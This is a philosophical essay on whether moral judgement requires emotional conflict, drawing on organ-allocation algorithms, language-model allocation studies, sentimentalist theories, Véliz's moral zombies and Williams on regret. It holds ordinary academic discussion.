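# Whether Moral Judgement Requires Emotional Conflict, and Whether Machine Decisions Should Be Judged Differently from Human Ones

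## What the question asks

Moral philosophers and moral psychologists ask whether moral judgement requires emotional conflict. The question now applies to machines too, because computers take part in decisions about people's lives. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two children who will each die without it, and either a doctor or a computer has to choose between them. Most people expect the doctor to find the choice agonising, but suppose she reads both files and picks a child without distress. Suppose the computer, which is usually assumed to feel nothing, picks the same child. People disagree about whether either has made a moral judgement, and about whether the other child's parents have a complaint that they would not have had if the chooser had suffered over the decision.

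The case comes from an experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), in which 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital. In half of the versions he can save Johnny, aged five, or an equally sick boy of six. Some readers learned that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. On a scale of outrage from 1 to 7, the easy decision averaged 4.37 and the difficult one 3.18, and it hardly mattered which boy he saved. In the other versions Robert weighed Johnny's life against a million dollars of other hospital spending, and a difficult decision drew more outrage (4.48) than an easy one (3.23). Difficulty therefore reduced outrage when Robert was choosing between two lives but increased it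 when he was weighing a life against money. Because the story ties difficulty to time, it is unclear whether readers blamed the quick Robert for a lack of anguish or for a lack of care.

### Judgements, decisions and agents

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, give everyday examples, such as judging that a police officer acted wrongly by killing someone. A moral decision is a choice of what to do where moral reasons bear on the options. Someone can make a moral judgement without having a decision to make, or decide against their own judgement. For example, a nurse with no say in the matter can judge that a liver should go to the younger of two boys. The doctor can judge the same and then, under pressure from the older boy's father, give it to the older boy.

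In this thin sense, a computer makes a moral decision when its output determines who gets the liver, because moral reasons bear on the options whether or not the computer responds to them. Whether it also makes a moral judgement is disputed. Moral agency requires still more, since a moral agent can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. A hospital could use a coin toss to choose the recipient, but the coin would not be a moral agent because it can do none of these things.

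### What makes a choice a dilemma

Psychologists often use "moral dilemma" for any choice that advances one moral value at the expense of another. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, think this is far too broad. In their example, a person on the way to meet a friend for coffee sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help breaks a promise, but anyone who later described the choice as a real moral dilemma would sound ridiculous or sinister. The right choice is easy to see and should be easy to live with. They call such cases trivial moral trade-offs.

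In a genuine moral dilemma, as they define it, every option open to the agent has at least one strong moral reason against it, and it is in some sense morally appropriate for the agent to feel torn about what to do and conflicted about whichever option they choose. The agent can still know the right answer. They describe a soldier who must leave injured civilians to die because attending to them would endanger his unit and break direct orders. He may be certain that he is doing the right thing, and it is still fitting that he finds it heart-wrenching.

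The second condition concerns the conflict a person ought to feel, whether or not they feel it. A doctor too jaded to be troubled by the two boys still faces a dilemma, and guilt over the missed coffee, however intense, doesn't make that case one. Because the definition includes fitting conflict, it is true by stipulation that genuine dilemmas call for it. It remains open whether the liver case is a dilemma of this kind, and what, if anything, is wrong with a chooser who lacks the feeling. A critic who thinks anguish is never fitting could accept every fact about the two boys and still conclude that the hospital faces a hard trade-off rather than a dilemma.

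Philosophers often use "dilemma" more narrowly, to mean a situation in which every option is morally wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call these ultimate dilemmas, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. The standard example is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must choose one of her two children to be murdered, or both will be. Some think she does something terrible whichever child she names, while others think she does no wrong because she does the best she can, however it feels to her. People disagree in the same way about whether the doctor in the liver case wrongs the boy she passes over or does right by saving one child when she could not save two.

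### Cognitive conflict and felt conflict

The phrase "feeling torn" can mean two different states. In cognitive conflict, a person is drawn to incompatible options and divided about which is right. Felt conflict, also called emotional conflict, is the distress and reluctance that go with such a choice. Psychologists have measured both. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite work by Mata in which cognitive conflict predicted the judgement that neither option was totally acceptable or totally unacceptable. They also cite a study by Krosch and colleagues that asked people which values would guide their choice in a dilemma. The more people endorsed values that favoured the option they rejected, the harder they found the choice and the more they expected to worry about having made a mistake.

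Felt conflict and cognitive conflict usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other, but they can occur separately. The soldier has felt conflict without cognitive conflict, since he knows what to do. A transplant surgeon thirty years into the job might have cognitive conflict without felt conflict, unable to say which boy has the better claim but no longer distressed by it. Anyone who says that a good chooser must be torn has to say which state matters. Moral residue, the philosophers' term for regret or guilt that may fittingly remain after a choice, belongs with felt conflict, since it can persist in someone who is sure they chose correctly.

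Much of the experimental work uses a different kind of case, the sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several. In the trolley case known as Switch, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the train is to push a man into its path. May and Kumar report that the vast majority of people in many countries accept the sacrifice in Switch, while most people reject it in Footbridge, although the numbers are the same. Researchers call harming one person to save more lives the utilitarian choice, and keeping to the rule against harming the deontological choice. These labels describe only the option chosen, so someone who would push the man need not hold a utilitarian theory or care much about strangers in general.

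Dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick emotional reactions from slower reasoning, builds on the picture Footbridge suggests, in which emotion favours one option and arithmetic the other. The liver case does not fit that picture. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that the same value, the life of a small boy, is at stake on both sides, so it is highly implausible that emotion supports one option and reason the other. Footbridge may be simple for a machine that has no aversion to pushing people, but a machine without emotions would still have to choose which of two equally sick boys gets the only liver.

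### How a machine arrives at a choice

Machines already rank patients for liver transplants, and the need to rank them is pressing. In *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report that 815 people were on the UK liver list on 1 April 2023 and 1,148 more joined over the next twelve months. Of the two groups combined, 45 per cent received a transplant within that year.

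A rule-based allocation system applies an order of priority that people wrote down beforehand. In the one that NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs for the United Kingdom, a committee weighed the priorities when it wrote the rules, and the computer only applies them. Under NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), most livers go first to super-urgent patients, whose order depends on blood group and time since registration, then to patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, and so on down a fixed sequence of tiers. Less urgent adults and larger children are on one of two lists. The smaller list is ordered by waiting time, with ties going to the patient with the lower registration number. The other is ordered by a calculated score. For each suitable donor, the program picks between the two lists at random, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing the smaller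 list and a 90 per cent chance of choosing the other.

A trained scoring model gets its numbers from data. Most of the less urgent adults on the UK list have a Transplant Benefit Score. To construct it, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, used registry records of past patients to build one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The score is in essence a subtraction:

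benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Suppose one patient would live one year without the liver and four with it, and another would live two years without it and four and a half with it. The first would gain three years and the second two and a half, so the first gets the offer. The real calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, and the program carries the result to five decimal places. A difference in the fifth decimal place therefore decides the ranking just as a difference of years would. A doctor might consider two patients that close to be equal, but the program will almost never produce a tie. If it does, the registration number decides.

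Which of these methods would apply to the two boys depends on the country. In the UK, unless they qualify for one of the urgent tiers, a liver suitable for them goes to a transplant centre, where doctors choose which child receives it. In the United States, the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2017) gave each candidate under twelve a score meant to reflect the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. According to OPTN (2019), the matching system removed candidates of the wrong size or blood type and ranked the rest, and offers had to follow that order. The choice between a doctor and a computer thus describes two existing arrangements, although a surgeon can still turn down the organ in either.

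Researchers have trained scoring models on moral choices as well as on survival. They show people pairs of patients, record who they think should get the organ, and fit weights to attributes such as age until the weighted sum reproduces the answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the US public about kidney allocation to see what such a model might miss. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express, four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they lacked confidence in their judgements. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these responses are, but they do show that a standard model, which assumes stable preferences, can give a definite score on behalf of people who were undecided.

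A language model works differently again. Its developers train a large network to predict the next word in text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer. It has no priority list for organs unless someone supplies one. A user describes two patients and asks the model to choose one, and the model gives its choice in the text it generates. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on fourteen pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model answered the whole set sixty times. Human respondents gave the minority answer about 17 per cent of the time, and the models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. In further tests, the models could choose to flip a coin but rarely did. Sixty runs of one model resemble one person answering sixty times more than they resemble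 sixty people, so the difference in spread is weaker evidence than it appears. The models' reluctance to flip a coin is more relevant, because a chooser who saw two claims as evenly matched would have had a reason to do so.

### Three questions in one

"Does morality require felt conflict?" can be read as at least three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from answering one with arguments about another.

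The question may be whether a verdict without feeling counts as a moral judgement. In May and Kumar's terms, rationalists hold that moral judgement can rest on reasoning alone, while sentimentalists hold that emotion is essential to it. May and Kumar treat reasoning as conscious or unconscious inference from existing beliefs to new ones, and emotion as involving inherently pleasant or unpleasant states. Sentimentalism in this sense doesn't require conflict, so steady compassion for both boys would satisfy it. It is also unclear when the feeling must occur. May and Kumar raise the possibility that emotion shapes the capacity for moral judgement in childhood and that the mature capacity can then work without it. On that view, the numb surgeon still makes moral judgements, but a computer that reached the same verdict without such a history might not.

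Or the question may be whether feeling helps a chooser reach the right verdict. This is largely a matter of evidence, and the answer could vary from case to case. Dread might make the doctor read the files a second time, but it might also bias her towards the boy whose mother she met in the corridor. If the boys' claims are equal, there is no single right verdict for feeling to help her reach.

The last possibility is that the chooser owes some feeling to those who lose by the choice. The verdict may be correct and the judgement genuine, but the complaint is that a child died and the person who made the decision was unmoved.

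A person can answer these questions in almost any combination. A rationalist may say that the unfeeling doctor made a moral judgement, and a good one, but still owes the dead boy's parents her sorrow. A sentimentalist may hold that someone without emotions could not make a moral judgement, but that anguish at the time of a decision clouds judgement. A utilitarian can value a feeling without thinking that anyone is owed it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many utilitarians would value an initial reluctance to make such choices, because reluctant people tend to do more good over a lifetime, while insisting that one should sometimes override it.

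The answers also have different consequences for the computer. If moral judgement needs emotion, an unfeeling computer's output is not a moral judgement, though it may still send the liver to the right child. If feeling matters only because it improves accuracy, an equally accurate machine is no worse for lacking it. If the family whose child is not chosen is owed sorrow, greater accuracy cannot replace it, and the hospital has to ask whether someone else, such as the director who installed the system, can offer that sorrow instead.

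## The view that moral judgement requires feeling

The best-known argument for sentimentalism comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. It is about what moves people to act, and emotional conflict is not part of it.

### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observes that moral judgements affect what people do. Someone who concludes that she ought to repay a debt usually feels some motivation to repay it. Hume argues that reason alone can't produce this motivation. As he understands it, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers facts, including the effects of actions. Neither kind of discovery moves a person who doesn't already care about the outcome. A doctor may learn that a drug will stop a child's pain, but this won't move her to give it unless she wants the pain to stop. If moral judgements move people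 and reason alone doesn't, then moral judgements are not conclusions of reason alone.

Hume uses the example of a wilful murder to explain where moral judgements come from. He asks the reader to examine it from every side and look for the fact that makes it wicked. The reader will find motives, intentions and a death, but no wickedness until he looks into himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. As May and Kumar explain the tradition, reasoning may be needed to see what an act will lead to, but a person who could feel nothing in response to the pain or pleasure it causes couldn't make a distinctively moral judgement about it.

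Critics can attack either premise. A nurse at the end of a double shift may judge that she ought to telephone a dead patient's brother and feel no inclination to do it. If hers is a real moral judgement, such judgements don't always move people. A Humean can answer that she would feel inclined to call on a better day, but this weakens the claim, since moral judgement would then require only a tendency to feel. Followers of Kant reject the other premise. They think a rational person can be moved by seeing that an act is required, without any prior desire. Much of the later dispute about machines repeats this one, because people who think machines can't judge morally often mean that nothing matters to a machine.

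### Prinz and Nichols

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz argues that emotion is part of moral judgement itself. He holds that to think stealing is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a standing disposition to feel emotions such as anger at a thief or guilt at one's own theft. People can have this disposition without feeling the emotions at that moment, so they don't stop thinking that stealing is wrong when they fall asleep. Prinz imagines someone who knows that killing causes grief and breaks the law, but has no tendency to feel anything about a killing, whether his own or anyone else's. Prinz thinks this person knows what other people call wrong but doesn't himself think it wrong. The view also explains why moral judgements move people to act, which was Hume's starting point, since anger and guilt push people to act.

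Sentimentalists often cite moral dumbfounding as further support. People who read about someone eating a dead dog or passionately kissing a sibling tend to call the act immoral and then struggle to explain why. An emotional reaction would explain this, but so would other accounts that don't require sentimentalism. May and Kumar reply that people may have reached the verdict by unconscious reasoning, or may have reasonably assumed that such acts cause psychological harm and struggle to explain their verdict only because the experimenter denies this.

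Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004) he argues that ordinary judgements about harm depend on both rules about what people may not do and an emotional response to suffering. Emotion alone isn't enough. People are distressed when an earthquake kills a child, but they don't judge that the earthquake did wrong, because it broke no rule. Rules alone aren't enough either, since people treat the rules of table manners as less serious and think a host or teacher could suspend them.

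Nichols tested whether feeling makes this difference by asking people about disgusting breaches of manners, such as a dinner guest spitting in his water glass before drinking from it. People tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, which they didn't say of ordinary bad manners. Those who were less easily disgusted were less inclined to say the spitting would still be wrong. If disgust can give a rule of etiquette some of the authority of a moral rule, distress at suffering may do the same for rules against harm. These findings are good evidence that feeling changes how people treat a rule, but much weaker evidence that a person who applied the rule without the feeling would not be making a moral judgement.

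### Three claims about emotion

These arguments run together three claims, and they differ in what they imply about machines.

The weakest version of the view is the causal claim that emotions produce moral judgements. Even if this were true of every human moral judgement, it would not rule out moral judgement by machines, because it describes how people reach verdicts and leaves open whether something else could reach them another way. For example, an accountant may notice an error because she is anxious, but a spreadsheet may flag the same error without anxiety.

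The stronger, developmental claim is that a being needs emotion to learn moral concepts. A later section discusses evidence from psychopathy and brain injury on whether this is true of humans. Even if it is, the claim excludes machines only if there is no other way to learn these concepts. A language model learns how people use the word "wrong" from text by people who had feelings about wrongdoing, so a sentimentalist might say that it has only borrowed the concept.

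Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares "wrong" with "red". Imagine a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but according to Rodogno she can't grasp why a colour is soothing or tiring, because that depends on how the colour looks. He thinks a being without moral emotions would have a similar gap in its grasp of "wrong". Semler thinks this standard is too demanding. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even learn the neural mechanism behind it, and Semler finds it implausible that she has no concept of colour at all. Semler seems right that she has the concept, but a practical worry remains because she relies on a device calibrated by people who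 can see. A machine that learned morality from human verdicts might likewise go wrong on cases unlike any that humans have judged, and only testing could show whether it does.

Prinz holds the strongest version of this view, the constitutive claim that an emotion, or a disposition to have one, is part of what a moral judgement is. Nichols's account doesn't need this claim, because it allows someone to apply a rule against harm without having the feeling on that occasion. Only the constitutive claim implies by definition that an emotionless machine cannot make moral judgements, however accurate its verdicts. Showing that machines are emotionless requires a further premise.

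Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls the usual reasoning for that premise the naïve argument: anything that has emotions must be able to feel, machines can't feel, and so machines can't have emotions. He disputes the first step, using anger as his example. He argues that a judgement is essential to anger but no particular feeling or bodily state is, because people can regulate both. A woman who has controlled her pulse and temper may still be angry with the colleague who cheated her. A machine with general intelligence could therefore be angry if it could make the right judgement, although Vaidya thinks it could not be in a rage, which requires feeling.

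This does little to fit machines into Prinz's theory, because Prinz follows William James in treating emotions as perceptions of changes in the body, and a computer in a rack has no body. Also, if anger consists in judging that someone has done wrong, it presupposes a moral judgement, so a sentimentalist can't explain moral judgement by anger without circularity. If Vaidya is right about anger, then, machines might have moral emotions, but the same view would make emotion less fundamental to morality than sentimentalists believe.

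### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, argues from experience instead of from a theory of emotion. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures of this sort that give to charity, betray their friends and rescue strangers, and never feel remorse or pity or anything else. She thinks that algorithms already resemble them in part, because they do some of the things that moral agents do and feel nothing. Her argument that neither is a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

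1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits she can't prove the fourth premise, but says she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either. She places the burden of proof on those who think algorithms have feelings. Researchers have since found emotion-like states inside language models, but even if a state has effects similar to those of fear, we may not know whether it feels like anything.

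The argument depends most on the third premise, which Véliz supports with small cases. In one, someone asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason if it has never felt pain. In another, a robot sees a person struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the robot is following an instruction, because it has no desire to relieve anyone's arms and no idea what aching arms are like. She concludes that for a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number to show their weight. That fairly describes the UK's liver-ranking program, which has no desire for any patient to live longer.

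Some of Véliz's supporting observations are out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers. She could reply that the user's argument acts on the model as one more instruction, as the sight of the shopping does on the robot. But then the machine's behaviour no longer shows the difference between persuading it and programming it, and the third premise needs other support.

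Semler's paper is the fullest recent reply. Semler grants that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning, but denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Semler goes through the abilities that moral agency is supposed to require and argues that each could exist without experience. Beliefs don't usually feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but no sensation accompanies the belief. Many desires don't feel like anything either. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard, and her wanting it consists in what it leads her to do.

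Pain is the harder case, since a being without experience would obviously not know what it feels like. Semler answers that such a being could know everything else about pain, including that people in pain want it to stop, how it changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. That would be enough for it to know its obligations. People already rely on this kind of knowledge when they think about pains they have never had. For example, they can understand why it would be wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one.

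Véliz agrees that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, and says that a man who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, which everyone who worries about octopuses has, so the octopus example doesn't quite answer her. Semler sees this difficulty and asks how so little experience could make people able to understand so much. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach a person what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it did. If listening and reasoning are how people understand most of the harms they have never suffered, it is unclear what having felt some minor pain, such as a stubbed toe, adds to that understanding.

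A defender of Véliz can say that feeling adds no information but gives a person a sense of why pain counts at all. Without it, on this view, the rule against causing pain would be like the rule that bishops move diagonally, which a player can follow perfectly and see no point in. This returns the dispute to Hume, and the functional reply is that a state may count as concern because of what it does. On this reply, a machine is concerned about people, whatever it does or doesn't feel, if it has a state that makes it notice when they are hurt, look for ways to help, give up other goals to do so, and check that the help worked. Véliz's answer is that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel the pull of the reason. Semler thinks this mistakes the usual human case for a necessary one, since people sometimes follow an argument to a conclusion that they feel no pull towards.

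Véliz has two further objections to the functional reply. First, machines pursue proxies for morality. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. Training has replaced much of this kind of programming, but the answers people prefer are still only a proxy for the right ones. This is a reason to expect mistakes, though people with strong feelings make mistakes too. Her second objection, which she considers more important, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. This serious danger is a reason to be careful about what we call machines, but it doesn't show that judging requires feeling. A hospital can credit a doctor with moral judgement and still hold its director responsible for appointing her.

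Her argument is more persuasive about responsibility than about judgement. As she says, locking a robot in a cell punishes nobody if the robot doesn't mind being there. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler asks why we should not hold it responsible. Some philosophers would answer that responsibility involves being able to feel guilt when others blame us, and Semler concedes that the paper won't convince them and may even make them more attached to emotion-based theories. But the zombie can still judge correctly that what it did was wrong, and state its reasons. Semler also concedes that the case is partly speculative, since nothing yet exists that has moral understanding but no consciousness, and does not count simple chatbots as moral agents. The paper concludes that those who require experience have yet to explain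 what it contributes, which seems correct on the arguments so far.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which concerns weapons that would choose and attack targets without human control. They offer two objections that are meant to hold however much the technology improves.

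The first argument, set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles, and they can't. In support, the three philosophers cite John McDowell's 1979 argument that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. They leave open what judgement requires instead. Candidates include phenomenal consciousness and practical wisdom, and they think both are beyond a programmed machine.

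The argument depends on the premise that machines need a code, which is given little defence. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that a machine could learn from a large set of examples without anyone writing down the principles. Language models are now ordinarily built this way. McDowell denied that anyone could state morality in rules, and nobody can read moral rules off the numbers in a trained model, even if one calls the model a code because it consists of numbers and a procedure for using them. Learning from examples doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it means that machines might be able to judge even if McDowell is right about morality. Semler also points out that a difficulty about codes concerns how people program machines, not whether machines are conscious.

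Their other objection would hold even if a machine chose exactly the targets that a good soldier would choose:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons at all, because it has no desires or beliefs and can't regard anything as a reason.
3. So a machine that makes such decisions doesn't make them for the right reasons, even when it decides correctly.
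4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting it make them.

Semler would reject the second premise, arguing that beliefs and desires don't need experience. If the premise is true, the argument depends on the first premise, read as saying that having no reasons is the same kind of failing as having bad ones. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes the two cases meant to show this. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and obeys its rules, but he kills because he hates the enemy's race. Most people think it would be wrong to send him, and the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons. Sociopathic Soldier hates nobody and is unmoved by killing. The argument is that if it is wrong to send him too, it is also wrong to send a machine, which is unmoved in the same way.

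The step from the racist to the sociopath is weaker than it looks. Racist Soldier has something bad in him, which the machine lacks. Sociopathic Soldier lacks something good, but people who hear about him probably also suspect that he will one day shoot a prisoner when nobody is watching. That suspicion is hard to set aside, even when the story says that he follows the rules. If the unease comes from the suspicion, it wouldn't apply to a machine that had proved more reliable than ordinary soldiers. Some unease may remain, because something does seem wrong when a person is killed by someone to whom the death means nothing. But then we need to know how much that matters compared with other considerations.

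Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with invented figures. A soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while a machine with no moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the soldier for the quality of his reasons would mean fifteen more attacks on the wrong target in every hundred attacks. Anyone who accepts the argument still has to say how large a difference in error rates would outweigh it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong ones may be preferable.

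Madock also tries to reduce the argument to absurdity. He imagines a war that nations agree to fight entirely with machines in an area without civilians, so that nobody is hurt. He says such a war must be permissible, yet the argument would condemn it because the machines would still act for no reasons. This objection is weaker than the comparison of error rates, because Purves and his co-authors are concerned with decisions about human life and death, and the machines in Madock's war make none. They also describe a strong reason against using the weapons, which a large enough moral advantage could outweigh, rather than calling for an absolute ban.

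These replies rest on the idea that a verdict can be correct whoever or whatever reaches it. If the sicker boy ought to get the liver, that is so whether a doctor, a computer or a coin selects him, and his parents have good reason to prefer whichever selects correctly most often. This is a good reason to care about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the computer has made a moral judgement, any more than the coin has. A sentimentalist can accept the argument and regard the computer as a reliable instrument. The argument also depends on someone being able to tell which verdict is correct. When the two boys' claims are equal, people may care more about how the computer chose.

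### Emotion without felt conflict

Even if every argument in this section is right, none shows that a moral judge must feel torn. Véliz requires acquaintance with pleasure and pain. The doctor who picks a child without distress has felt both, so she meets this requirement and the computer does not, although neither agonised. Nichols requires a rule and an emotional response to suffering, and a person who is horrified by cruelty and has no doubts about it has both. Madock's argument requires the right reasons, though he contrasts Racist Soldier with a soldier who kills from duty and regrets having to. That regret is the closest any of these arguments comes to felt conflict, and a soldier can feel it while being certain that he must kill.

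Hume says that feeling need not be turbulent. In the part of the *Treatise* where he argues that reason can't move us, he describes calm passions, such as kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason and know them more by their effects than by how they feel. A doctor moved by a calm passion could fully meet Hume's requirement for feeling. This also lends some support to the functional reply, since a passion known mainly by its effects is close to a state defined by what it does.

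Of these theories, Prinz's comes closest to showing that moral judgement involves emotional conflict. If judging that something counts morally against an act involves a sentiment against the act, then a doctor who sees a genuine dilemma clearly has a sentiment against passing over each of the two boys. But a sentiment in Prinz's sense is a disposition, so she can have both without feeling both that afternoon. Even if she does feel both, she may feel them one after the other as she reads the files, and neither has to amount to distress or reluctance. The conclusion that she ought to be torn requires a further premise, that a person who sees strong reasons on both sides should feel their force when she chooses, and none of these theories of moral judgement includes it.

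## The view that a hard choice should be felt as hard

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to accept that further premise. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he argued that when two moral claims conflict and a person acts on one, the other still applies. The doctor who gives the liver to one boy also had a strong reason to give it to the other, and that reason remains after the operation. On this view, a doctor who feels nothing about the second boy is overlooking part of her situation.

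### The claim that survives

Williams thought that moral claims resemble desires more than beliefs, because they too can outlast a decision against them. Suppose a man believes that the last train leaves at eleven, then reads in a timetable he trusts that it leaves at 10.40. Once he accepts the timetable, nothing is left of his earlier belief. Desires often persist. A woman who wants to spend June at sea and also wants a job that starts in June may take the job, be sure she was right to, and still want to be at sea.

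Williams's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who in the legend can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Williams denied that it would be irrational for Agamemnon to lie awake over her death, even if he was convinced that he had acted for the best. Similarly, in a smaller case, someone who breaks a promise to a friend to drive a neighbour to hospital has done the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation, because the emergency did not simply cancel the promise.

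Philosophers had a logical reason for denying that both claims survive:

1. The doctor ought to give the liver to the first boy.
2. She ought to give it to the second boy.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
5. So she can give one liver to both boys, which is false.

Williams kept the first two statements and rejected the third. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, defended dilemmas differently in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). She held that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible situation. She imagined a two-player card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules give no winner when one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but they are consistent because many deals never produce that clash. In the same way,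 a rule to save every sick child is consistent, although a hospital with one liver and two children who need it can't obey the rule.

Marcus also thought that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to make such conflicts as rare as possible, and that guilt after an unavoidable failure motivates them to do so. A hospital director who feels guilty about the second boy may campaign for more organ donors. But this is a reason for someone at the hospital to feel guilty, not necessarily the person who chose.

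### Regret without fault

In "Moral Luck", first published in 1976, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident, including a passenger in the cab, will regret it, but the driver will feel something the others don't, because he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. It often includes a wish to make amends, which an insurance payment would not satisfy. Williams thought that friends would rightly try to talk the driver out of his distress, but that people would have some doubts about a driver they could console too easily.

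The driver made no choice, so his case is not a dilemma. But if his painful feeling is fitting although he did nothing wrong, the doctor's can be too. She is also more closely connected to the death than he is, because she knew when she chose that one boy would probably die.

Rosalind Hursthouse, a New Zealand philosopher, builds such feelings into her account of good character. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) she distinguishes deciding what to do from assessing whether the act was a good deed. In one of her examples, a man has made two women pregnant and promised to marry each of them. Perhaps he ought to marry one rather than the other, but he can't congratulate himself for doing so. A virtuous person would never have got into his position, though she may face a tragic dilemma through bad luck. In Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's summary of Hursthouse's view, a virtuous person facing such a dilemma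 acts only with great hesitation, reluctance and regret.

Hursthouse's view owes much to Aristotle, although Aristotle's virtuous person does what is right without inner struggle. She expects reluctance because a dilemma requires a good person to do something that normally only a callous or disloyal person would do. A doctor who cares about sick children doesn't stop caring about one of them when the other gets the liver. The doctor's regret comes from the concern that made her a good doctor, and if she felt none, that would be evidence that she lacked that concern. But a doctor who still cares might feel no regret, because exhaustion or thirty years of practice can deaden the feeling.

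Williams and Hursthouse ask for slightly different things. Williams's argument supports regret about the claim that went unmet, and a doctor who decides in a minute and grieves that evening fully meets that standard. Hursthouse also expects hesitation and reluctance at the time of the choice, which is closer to what people usually mean by being torn.

### The reply that guilt is a mistake

Earl Conee argued in "Against Moral Dilemmas" (1982) that nobody ever faces a situation where every option is wrong, and that feelings of guilt don't show otherwise. People can feel guilty about things they could not have prevented. A decent upbringing makes a person recoil from letting a child die, and she will still recoil in the rare case where she can't save everyone. Her guilt is understandable and may even reflect well on her. But guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, which is false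 if she chose rightly.

Other critics of dilemmas, including Terrance McConnell, add that an observer can easily mistake regret for guilt. Regret requires only the thought that something bad has happened, and anyone can think that about the second boy. If the doctor's distress is regret, it fits the facts and doesn't suggest that she did wrong.

This reply works well against anyone who infers from guilt that the agent must have done wrong. It works less well against agent-regret, which the driver can feel without falsely believing he was at fault, and which differs from a passenger's detached sorrow. Anyone who also rejects agent-regret has to say that the driver should feel exactly what the passenger feels, and few people would want to say that.

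Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a 2020 study of hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas in which Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues distinguished affective regret, such as self-blame, from cognitive regret, the belief that another decision would have been better. Many choices, especially utilitarian ones, produced affective regret with little cognitive regret. Both Williams and Conee would expect this result, since Conee agrees that people feel guilty after choices they still endorse.

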